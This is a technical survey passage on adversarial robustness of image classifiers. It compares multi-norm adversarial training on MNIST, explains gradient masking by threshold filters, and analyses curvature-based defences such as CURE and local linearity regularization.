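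Schott and colleagues also built a classifier that fits a separate generative model to each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. One version kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but 8% under ℓ∞ attacks, while another, which rounded its inputs, kept 77% under ℓ∞ attacks but 39% under ℓ2 attacks.

### Gradient attacks against gradient-free attacks

Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture from scratch once each for budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. The ℓ1 budget can turn ten black pixels white, and the ℓ2 budget can turn four. They tested each network on 1,000 images with both gradient and gradient-free attacks. For ℓ1, the main gradient attack was SLIDE, their variant of PGD that moves many coordinates at once. The gradient-free attack was Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores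 pixels one by one for as long as the label stays wrong.

All figures below are accuracies in per cent. The union column also counts several attacks that the table leaves out.

| Trained against | ℓ∞, all attacks | ℓ1, SLIDE | ℓ1, Pointwise | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
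| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 0.4 |

The ℓ∞-trained network kept 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but it classified only 68 of the 1,000 images correctly under the attacks in all three norms. With the best attack for each image, its accuracy was 12.1% in ℓ1 and 11.3% in ℓ2, compared with 12.4% and 8.5% for the undefended network. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore added almost no robustness in the other two norms.

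An evaluator who ran only SLIDE and PGD would have overestimated the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under attack, at 66.9% in ℓ1 and 78.1% in ℓ2. For the other three networks, the gradient attacks were stronger than the gradient-free ones, as they should be. For the ℓ∞-trained network, the gradient-free attacks were stronger in ℓ1 and ℓ2, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of gradient masking. In ℓ∞ the order was normal, since PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 91.1% and a gradient-free attack reduced it only to 98.5%.

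Schott and colleagues described the original model as overfitting the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh think this is somewhat unfair, since the model does what its makers trained it to do. They were not surprised by its poor accuracy in ℓ1 and ℓ2, but set out to explain why gradient attacks in those norms had failed to reveal it.

### Thresholds in the first layer

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position it takes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it and adds a constant, and a ReLU unit then replaces any negative result with 0. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that their robust model used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight does not combine neighbouring pixels. For each pixel value x it computes

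z = ReLU(α(x − t)),

which is 0 until the pixel is brighter than the threshold t and rises in a straight line after that. In one of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained for their challenge, Tramèr and Boneh found these three filters:

- ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3));
- ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3));
- ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)).

The thresholds match the training budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, where all three filters still output 0. It can lower a white pixel from 1 to at most 0.7, where the two filters with a threshold of 0.3 still respond strongly. So the attacker can fade the strokes of a digit but cannot draw new ones that activate the large filters. Since hardly any of these filters switch on or off inside the ℓ∞ ball, the loss there is smooth and PGD can search it properly.

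An attacker in ℓ1 or ℓ2 can cross the thresholds. The ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, and the ℓ1 budget of 10 is enough for 20, but it is hard to know which pixels to raise. At a black pixel the slope of every threshold filter is zero, so the gradient doesn't show what would happen beyond 0.3. The remaining filters have very small weights and produce a small gradient. PGD scales this up to a full-sized step, but it may not point to the pixels that matter. The Boundary and Pointwise attacks avoid the problem because they start from a misclassified image, with the thresholds already crossed, and work back toward the original.

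Tramèr and Boneh consider a rival explanation, that adversarial training simply makes the gradients much smaller. They argue that this would not explain how well gradient attacks work on the same network in ℓ∞.

### The loss for a single pixel

Suppose a single black pixel passes through one threshold filter, z = ReLU(x − 0.3), and later layers give the correct class a lead of 4 − 40z over the only other class. The loss is the usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−lead)).

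| Pixel value x | Filter output z | Lead | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −4 | 4.02 | 39 |

The loss is flat up to 0.3 and then rises steeply. At x = 0 both the gradient and the Hessian are zero, so the first-order and second-order approximations both predict a loss of 0.02 for any change. This prediction is exact for changes up to 0.3, so the loss is linear over the ℓ∞ ball, with a slope of zero. The ℓ2 ball of radius 2 around the same image lets the pixel reach 1, where the loss is 24. The gradient at the image is zero in both cases, so local linearity has to be checked across the whole ball in the relevant norm.

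Random starting points do little to help find the rise. A point drawn uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of radius 2 in 784 dimensions moves a typical pixel by only about 2/√784 ≈ 0.07, and roughly one such point in a hundred raises any pixel by more than 0.3.

The real network takes 784 pixels as input and has several layers, but its loss has a similar shape. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for sample images in the plane defined by two perturbations, one from PGD and one from a gradient-free attack. The surface looked like a step, with the loss hardly changing in the PGD direction and rising abruptly in the gradient-free direction, at right angles to it.

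The explanation depends on nearly all pixels being black or white, so it may not carry over to photographs. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network for CIFAR-10 did not show the same reversal. In ℓ1, SLIDE reduced its accuracy to 19.4%, while the Pointwise Attack reduced it only to 52.7%.

### Training against all three norms

An obvious remedy is to include ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in the training. Tramèr and Boneh tried this in two ways. For each image, the "avg" strategy trains on the adversarial examples from all three attacks, while the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. Both strategies used gradient attacks.

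| Strategy | ℓ∞, all attacks | ℓ1, SLIDE | ℓ1, Pointwise | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 76.7 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 49.9 |
| Max | 71.7 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 52.4 |

Union accuracy rose from 6.8% to about 50%. A network that matched the best single-norm network in every norm would reach 71.8% if the same images were hard in each norm. Some of the shortfall may come from a real conflict between the norms, which theory allows. But the networks had also learned threshold filters again, and the Boundary Attack was again stronger than PGD in ℓ2.

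The training objective favours this outcome. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1% against PGD in ℓ2, while the network trained on that attack scored 74.7%. Learning thresholds would have given the ℓ2-trained network a lower training loss but made it much less robust. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that it settled in a worse minimum of its objective that happened to generalise better to other attacks. When training includes ℓ∞ attacks, thresholds help the network resist them and also suppress the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training. PGD training had thus produced a network that resisted gradient-based attacks but was easy to attack with gradient-free methods.

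Tramèr and Boneh suggested addressing the problem by training on gradient-free attacks, which is slow, or by extending methods that prove robustness so that they cover several norms at once.

### Later results on the same task

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, kept gradient attacks but combined them differently. Their method, multi steepest descent, compares the norms at every step, whereas the "max" strategy runs three separate attacks and compares them only at the end. From the current perturbation, it takes one step suited to each norm, projects each result back into the ball for that norm, and continues from the result with the highest loss. A single attack can therefore change a few pixels sharply in one step and many pixels slightly in the next.

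They used the same architecture and budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, and ran most of the attacks with ten random restarts. Accuracies are again in per cent.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Avg | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Max | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

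In the first row, the ℓ∞-trained network fails again, with a union accuracy even lower than before. The "avg" and "max" networks also scored lower than Tramèr and Boneh's. Because the training settings and the set of attacks both differed, comparing methods within one table is safer than comparing them between the two papers. In this table, multi steepest descent scored 16 percentage points higher than "max", though its ℓ∞ accuracy is still far below the 90.3% of the network trained for that norm alone.

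Multi steepest descent was also more reliable. In Maini and colleagues' search over training settings, about 40% of its runs exceeded 50% accuracy against a smaller set of attacks, three gradient-based and one gradient-free. Only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40% accuracy. Nearly all the networks stayed above 50% when the test included only the gradient-based attacks, so most of the difference came from the gradient-free attack.

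The first layers fit Tramèr and Boneh's explanation. Networks with more threshold filters tended to be more vulnerable to gradient-free attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and multi steepest descent produced fewer of these filters. This is a correlation across trained networks, and something else about the training could explain both the filters and the vulnerability. The 58.4% is also only an upper bound.

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks whose robustness to more than one norm can be proved, and reported a union accuracy of 32.0% on MNIST. This figure is a lower bound that counts only images with a proof, so it cannot be ranked against one that counts every image the attacks failed on. Multi steepest descent has also become a baseline on harder data. In *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), for example, it has a union accuracy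 of 15.21% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

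## Reducing curvature: the CURE experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. By contrast, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues argued in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) that a network becomes more robust when its loss is more linear around each image. They tested this by training classifiers to have a loss with low curvature, a method they called CURE.

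### Too linear, or not linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is the one already seen in the dense linear classifier, where many tiny changes all push the score the same way. If each of n input values changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. An image with four times as many pixels therefore gives the attacker four times the effect for the same ℓ∞ budget, provided the weights have the same average size.

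They extended this to deep networks because designers choose components, such as ReLU units, that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their main evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method, which would be the best ℓ∞ attack if the loss really were linear. The method raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST at a budget of 0.25, and a convolutional network's to 87% on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1. These results show that the gradient points in a harmful direction, but not that the loss is linear all the way to the altered image.

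The two claims can both be true because they concern different terms in the second-order expansion of the loss, L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is about g·δ, which an ℓ∞ attacker can raise to ε‖g‖₁. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' argument is about ½ δᵀHδ, the extra rise that curvature adds. A model with a large gradient is fragile even if the curvature is zero, and upward curvature makes it more fragile.

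The two groups also want similar behavior from a network near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can be constant near each training image and still give different images different labels. Such a network is also linear near each image, with a slope of zero. The non-linearity they wanted is between images of different classes, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were concerned with the area immediately around each image.

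### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested whether networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network is piecewise linear because its output is a linear function of the image (plus a constant) until some unit switches on or off.

Their method, ExactLine, works through the network layer by layer to find every switching point on a straight line between two images. If a unit's input goes from −1 at one end of a segment to 3 at the other, the unit switches a quarter of the way along. ExactLine splits the segment there and passes the parts on to the next layer.

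They applied ExactLine to the lines between images and their FGSM versions, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the linear explanation required both ends of a line to lie on the same linear piece, these lines should have had no switching points, but they had many. The FGSM lines were also usually less linear than lines in random directions, crossing more pieces per unit of distance, though not by a large factor. For normally trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random density was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

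Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that many small kinks could still add up to an almost straight line, so they compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that they had falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation.

This is good evidence against using the gradient at the image to predict how far the loss will rise. It is weaker evidence against the claim that many small aligned changes cause the error, because FGSM had still succeeded on these images. Part of the difference may also come from the loss function, if the gradients compared were those of the loss. For example, a linear classifier with two classes might favor the correct class by 4 at the image and lose 1 of that lead per unit of Euclidean distance toward the boundary. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−lead)), the slope is 0.018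 at the image and 0.5 at the boundary, 28 times as steep, even though the direction of the gradient never changes and the linear explanation holds exactly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer pieces than normally trained ones over the same change in input. This held for PGD training and especially for DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds covering a whole region of inputs. They left open whether linearity makes networks robust, robust training makes them linear, or some other factor causes both.

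### How curvature shortens the distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a relation between curvature and the minimal ℓ2 distortion for two classes. The predicted label changes when the loss reaches a threshold t. For the usual loss, t = log 2 ≈ 0.69, where both classes have probability one half. Let c = t − L(x) be the rise in loss that the attacker needs, g the gradient of the loss at x, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

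Suppose the second-order expansion is exact. A perturbation of Euclidean length r can raise the first-order term by at most ‖g‖r and the second-order term by at most νr²/2. The attacker therefore cannot succeed until

‖g‖r + νr²/2 = c.

Solving this quadratic for r gives the lower bound in their Theorem 1:

r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ).

As ν approaches zero, the bound approaches c/‖g‖, the distance that a linear loss would give.

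An attacker can maximize both terms at once only if the gradient g is parallel to the unit vector u, the direction of greatest curvature. But the attacker can always move along u, where the slope is |g·u|, so replacing ‖g‖ with |g·u| in the formula gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when g and u are parallel. Otherwise, the gap between them depends on the alignment |g·u|/‖g‖, which ranges from 0 to 1.

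With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the bounds are:

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, alignment 0.43 | Upper bound, alignment 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the alignment over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found 0.43 before training a network on adversarial examples and 0.90 after. Two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. Since the gradient tends to point where the loss curves most, an attacker who follows it also benefits from the curvature.

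The increase to 0.90 may be a sign of a more linear network. For a two-class linear classifier with the usual loss, the score has no curvature, so all the curvature of the loss comes from the logarithm. As a result, the gradient and the top eigenvector are exactly parallel.

### What the theorem assumes

The comparison in the table changes the curvature while holding the loss and the gradient fixed, which may not be possible in real networks. In the two-class linear classifier, let p be the probability of the wrong class. The gradient has length p‖w‖ and the curvature is p(1 − p)‖w‖². Fixing the loss fixes p, so the only way to lower the curvature is to shrink the weights, which also shrinks the gradient. The distance to the boundary then grows, but not only because the curvature fell.

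The theorem also requires ν to be zero or positive. If the loss bends downward in every direction, the attacker has to go further than the linear formula predicts, so under the theorem's model such a loss is more robust than a linear one. In one dimension, with a slope of 1 and c = 1, a curvature of −0.4 increases the required distance from 1 to 1.38. With a curvature below −0.5, the quadratic peaks before it reaches the threshold, so no perturbation succeeds under the approximation.

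The most restrictive assumption is that the second-order expansion holds all the way to the boundary. In the linear classifier with a lead of 4, the true distance to the boundary is 4. At the image, the loss is 0.018, its slope is also 0.018 and its curvature is 0.0177. The linear formula gives a distance of 37.5. Theorem 1 gives 7.8, which is much closer but still almost twice the true distance, even though it is supposed to be a lower bound. It is too large because it uses the curvature at the image, and the curvature rises on the way to the boundary.

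The formula becomes a guarantee if we replace ν with an upper bound on the curvature everywhere. For this classifier, the curvature never exceeds 0.25, so the formula gives 2.25, which is below 4. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such a bound for deep networks from the properties of their layers, uses it to certify a radius around each image, and penalises the bound during training.

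### The bound under an ℓ∞ budget

The theorem is about ℓ2 perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mention only that it implies a bound for ℓ∞, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d. A bound derived directly for ℓ∞, which is not in their paper, also depends on how the gradient is spread over the pixels.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the first-order term is at most ε‖g‖₁. The squared Euclidean length is at most dε², so the second-order term is at most νdε²/2. The smallest ε that could succeed satisfies

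‖g‖₁ε + νdε²/2 = c.

The dimension d multiplies the curvature term. The table uses d = 3072, ν = 4 and ‖g‖₂ = c = 1. The last column assumes that the loss curves along only one coordinate. In the second row, the gradient is nonzero only along that same coordinate.

| Gradient | No curvature | Worst-case lower bound | Curvature along one coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all coordinates | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
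| In one coordinate | 1 | 0.013 | 0.5 |

A curvature of 4 halves the lower bound in ℓ2, from 1 to 0.5, for either gradient. In ℓ∞, it also halves the bound for the evenly spread gradient, but it divides the bound for the one-coordinate gradient by 79. In the worst case, this reduces the one-coordinate gradient's advantage in ℓ∞ from a factor of 55 to 1.4.

The worst case occurs when the loss curves most along a direction that changes every pixel by the same amount. An ℓ∞ attacker can then use all 3072 coordinates, even though the gradient is zero in 3071 of them. If the curvature is confined to the one coordinate where the gradient is nonzero, the distance is 0.5. The figures of 0.009 and 0.013 are lower bounds over all directions of curvature, so they are not predictions for a typical network. They show that ℓ∞ robustness depends on the direction of the curvature as well as its size.

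### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

To measure how adversarial training affects curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took normally trained ResNet-18 networks, a common convolutional design, and trained them further on adversarial examples generated by DeepFool. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Starting from these networks helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other changes that occur during training from scratch.

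They did not compute second derivatives directly. In a ReLU network, the class scores have zero second derivative almost everywhere, so an exact Hessian would miss the kinks between linear pieces. Instead, they measured how much the gradient changes over a short step h in a direction z:

Hz ≈ ( ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ) / h.

This also costs far less than computing all 3072 × 3072 entries.

When the sorted eigenvalues were averaged over 100 random test images, the original networks had a few large eigenvalues and the rest were close to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones. In plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space, the decision boundaries became flatter and moved further from the image.

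The attacks gave a consistent picture. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to twenty reduces accuracy by almost 38 percentage points on the original network, but by only 4 points on the fine-tuned network. If the gradient hardly changes within the ball, recomputing it at every step helps the attacker little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remark that the fine-tuned network, though more robust, is easier to fool in the sense that a simple attack does nearly as well as a complex one.

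### Training for low curvature

The lower curvature could have been a by-product of adversarial training. To test whether it contributes to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced curvature without training on adversarial examples.

A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. It equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z with independent, normally distributed entries, but estimating that average well takes many directions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which is about the stability of explanations of a network's decisions, notes that penalising the input Hessian explicitly often makes training four times slower. CURE reduces the cost by using a single direction for each image. Since only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point towards them, CURE sets

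z = sign(g) / ‖sign(g)‖₂

and trains the network to minimise

L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. This z is the direction of an FGSM step, so it suits the ℓ∞ budget, where curvature along such a direction can do the most harm. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign gave almost the same results.

CURE and adversarial training both evaluate the network at a shifted image. Adversarial training lowers the loss there, while CURE makes the gradient there similar to the gradient at the original image, without requiring the loss there to be low. CURE penalizes upward and downward curvature equally, although only upward curvature reduces the distance in Theorem 1.

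Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks with this objective for 20 epochs, increasing h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five and then holding it there. Their paper describes pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that scale, a Euclidean step of 1.5 changes each colour value by only 0.027, which would test the gradient very close to the image. If h instead refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, each colour value changes by 6.9/255, close to the attacker's usual budget. The scale affects how to interpret the method, because flattening the loss at a point is a much weaker result than flattening it across a ball.

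The penalty needs two backward passes through the network, while a strong attack in adversarial training needs around ten for each batch. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Attack | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
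| ResNet-18 | PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | None | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. The supplement to *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports a similar result for SVHN at a budget of 12/255, with 28.4% for CURE against a published 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE may fall short because adversarial training has effects beyond second order that CURE does not reproduce, or because their choices of h and γ were not the best.

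### Stronger attacks on CURE

A penalty on gradients could produce gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried other attacks on the larger network. Increasing PGD to 40 or 100 steps reduced the network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the network's outputs at random nearby points. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so PGD was the stronger attack, as expected when gradients are informative.

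Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested a published CURE network with stronger attacks. Their strongest, called Multi-Targeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class and succeeds if any search does. They also trained their own networks with CURE and with adversarial training, using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with attacks listed from weakest to strongest.

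| Network | No attack | FGSM, 20 steps | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |

Retraining raised CURE's accuracy under the strongest attack by almost 8 percentage points, to slightly above that of the published adversarially trained network. Qin and colleagues attribute the gains from retraining largely to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the weight updates as training proceeds. This is a reason for caution in interpreting the original gap between the two methods. When Qin and colleagues trained both the same way, adversarial training was ahead by 3.4 points.

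Under the weakest attack in the table, the retrained networks differed in accuracy by 8.2 points. As the attacks grew stronger, the adversarially trained network lost more accuracy than the CURE network, which lost only about 3 points between the weakest attack and the strongest. One would expect this if CURE had made the loss more linear than adversarial training had.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested both original CURE networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack. The larger network's accuracy fell from the reported 41.4% to 38.50%, and the smaller one's fell from 36.3% to 33.70%. The accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues fell by a similar amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several other defences in the same test lost more than 20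 percentage points, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

On its own, the gradient-free attack left the larger CURE network with 47.69% accuracy, so it was again weaker than the gradient attacks. CURE's original figures were a few points too high, but there is no sign that gradient masking produced most of its robustness.

### Did the lower curvature cause the robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works by reducing curvature, and that the reduction "is not a mere by-product". Their experiment is stronger evidence for this than a correlation would be, because they deliberately changed the curvature and then observed the robustness. During CURE fine-tuning, robust accuracy rose as curvature fell. Total curvature also fell, although the penalty applied to only one direction per image. The final eigenvalues were similar to those of an adversarially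 fine-tuned network.

Changing the activation function is another way to alter the curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature greatly reduce robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on new images gets worse as adversarial training continues. Because these networks were adversarially trained, the result does not show that low curvature is enough for robustness without adversarial training.

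CURE may also reduce the gradient, which is the main difficulty with the causal claim. When a network is confident about an image, the gradient of its loss there is usually small, and the penalty then keeps the gradient small at the shifted image too. This reduces the attacker's first-order gain as well as the second-order one. Qin and colleagues measure departures from linearity across the whole ball with a quantity they call γ (not CURE's penalty weight). They show that, under a local quadratic approximation, keeping γ small also limits the first-order term for the usual loss.

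Comparing networks with equal gradients but different curvatures would separate the two effects, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They note that earlier methods that penalised only the gradient had not produced much robustness on complex datasets or had not been thoroughly tested. This suggests that the curvature penalty adds some robustness, though the earlier methods also differed from CURE in other ways.

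The experiment shows that an intervention aimed at reducing curvature can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training. It does not establish how much of the effect comes from curvature alone, or that lower curvature explains all of the robustness adversarial training produces. The remaining gap in accuracy could be due to other causes.

### Flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary

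A loss can also become flatter without the classifier becoming more robust. Doubling all the weights of the linear classifier with a lead of 4 raises the lead to 8, but the lead then falls twice as fast, so the boundary is still at a distance of 4. The curvature of the loss at the image still drops from 0.0177 to 0.0013, because the classifier has become more confident.

Large scores can mislead an attacker in the same way. Croce and Hein studied a network from Atzmon and colleagues whose scores were so large that the computer rounded almost every entry of the loss gradient to zero. A gradient attack on the usual loss left the network with 79.67% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, while the full AutoAttack ensemble left it with 40.22%. Dividing all the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. The same two attacks left the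 larger CURE network with similar accuracies, 41.72% and 38.50%, so inflated scores explain little of its robustness.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, examined the relation between flatness and robustness more generally. They measured flatness with respect to weights, specifically those that turn the network's last internal features into class scores, whereas CURE deals with curvature with respect to the input. Their measure, relative sharpness, is for a single image

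κ = ‖w‖² · ( Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ) · ‖φ(x)‖²,

where w denotes these weights, pⱼ is the probability of class j and φ(x) is the vector of features. A small κ means a flat loss.

The two kinds of flatness are connected because a change in the features has the same effect on the scores as a suitable change in these weights. Walter and colleagues used this to derive a limit on how much the loss can rise when an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of δ. For a network whose weights are at a minimum of the loss, the limit has one term proportional to κδ² and another proportional to δ³. Flattening the loss shrinks only the first term, so even at κ = 0 the theorem guarantees a small rise in loss only within a limited distance.

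They tested this on normally trained networks by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. As in the doubled linear classifier, this scaling changes the flatness but essentially preserves the ranking of the classes, so the minimal distortions also stay essentially the same. With large factors, the loss stayed nearly constant along much of an attack's path and then rose suddenly. The flat region around an image was wider when κ was smaller at that image, but it was still too narrow to prevent the label from changing.

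Walter and colleagues then followed ten-step ℓ∞ PGD attacks at the usual budget of 8/255. Relative sharpness rose, peaked around the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss was high. The attacks had ended in flat regions, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley", where the networks gave the wrong label a high probability. Sharpness falls there because the sum over pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in the formula for κ is 0.5 when two classes each have a probability of 50% but 0.02 when one of them has 99%, whether or not that class is correct.

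This is consistent with the CURE results, because Walter and colleagues measured a different kind of curvature, and a flat region on the far side of the boundary can occur whether the starting image is robust or fragile. However, their findings count against treating low curvature at an image as evidence of robustness. Low curvature implies robustness only if it holds throughout the ball and the gradient is small enough that the linear part of the loss cannot reach the threshold within the budget.

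## Training for local linearity: the LLR experiment

CURE compares the gradients at just two points in the ball of allowed perturbations. In 2019, Qin and colleagues proposed a measure of how far the loss deviates from linearity over the entire ball, and trained networks to keep that deviation small. They called the method the local linearity regularizer (LLR). All of their experiments used ℓ∞ budgets.

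### The largest error of the linear prediction

The gradient g at an image x predicts that a perturbation δ will change the loss from L(x) to L(x) + g·δ. Qin and colleagues measure the worst error of this prediction within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |.

If the loss is exactly linear over the ball, γ is zero, however steep the slope. Together with the gradient, γ limits how far any perturbation in the ball can move the loss:

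|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x).

To prove this, add and subtract g·δ:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = g·δ + [ L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ ].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is at most γ by definition.

Hölder's inequality bounds |g·δ| by ε‖g‖₁, so the loss cannot exceed L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ anywhere in the ball. The predicted label is correct wherever the loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69.

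For an image with a loss of 0.2 and a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 8, the first-order term is at most 0.25 under a perturbation budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. If γ is 0.1, the loss never exceeds 0.55, and no perturbation within the budget can change the label. If γ is 10, the image cannot be robust. The linear prediction lies between −0.05 and 0.45 and the loss is never negative, so an error of 10 means the loss reaches at least 9.95 somewhere in the ball. At that point, the correct class has almost no probability.

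In practice nobody knows γ exactly, because finding it means searching 3072 dimensions for a maximum, just as an attack does. Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of gradient ascent, which gives only a lower bound, so the true γ may be larger than a measured value of 0.1. On the MNIST networks with threshold filters, for example, a gradient search for γ would get stuck where a gradient attack does.

### Training with fewer attack steps

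Qin and colleagues arrived at this measure while trying to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Most of that computation goes to the PGD steps inside the training loop, so they trained the same network (a WideResNet-28×10) on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps per batch, from 1 to 16, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured γ on the training images throughout training and tested the finished networks with their Multi-Targeted attack.

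| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Nearly all of the change happens between 2 and 4 attack steps. Going from 4 to 16 steps adds 0.23 percentage points.

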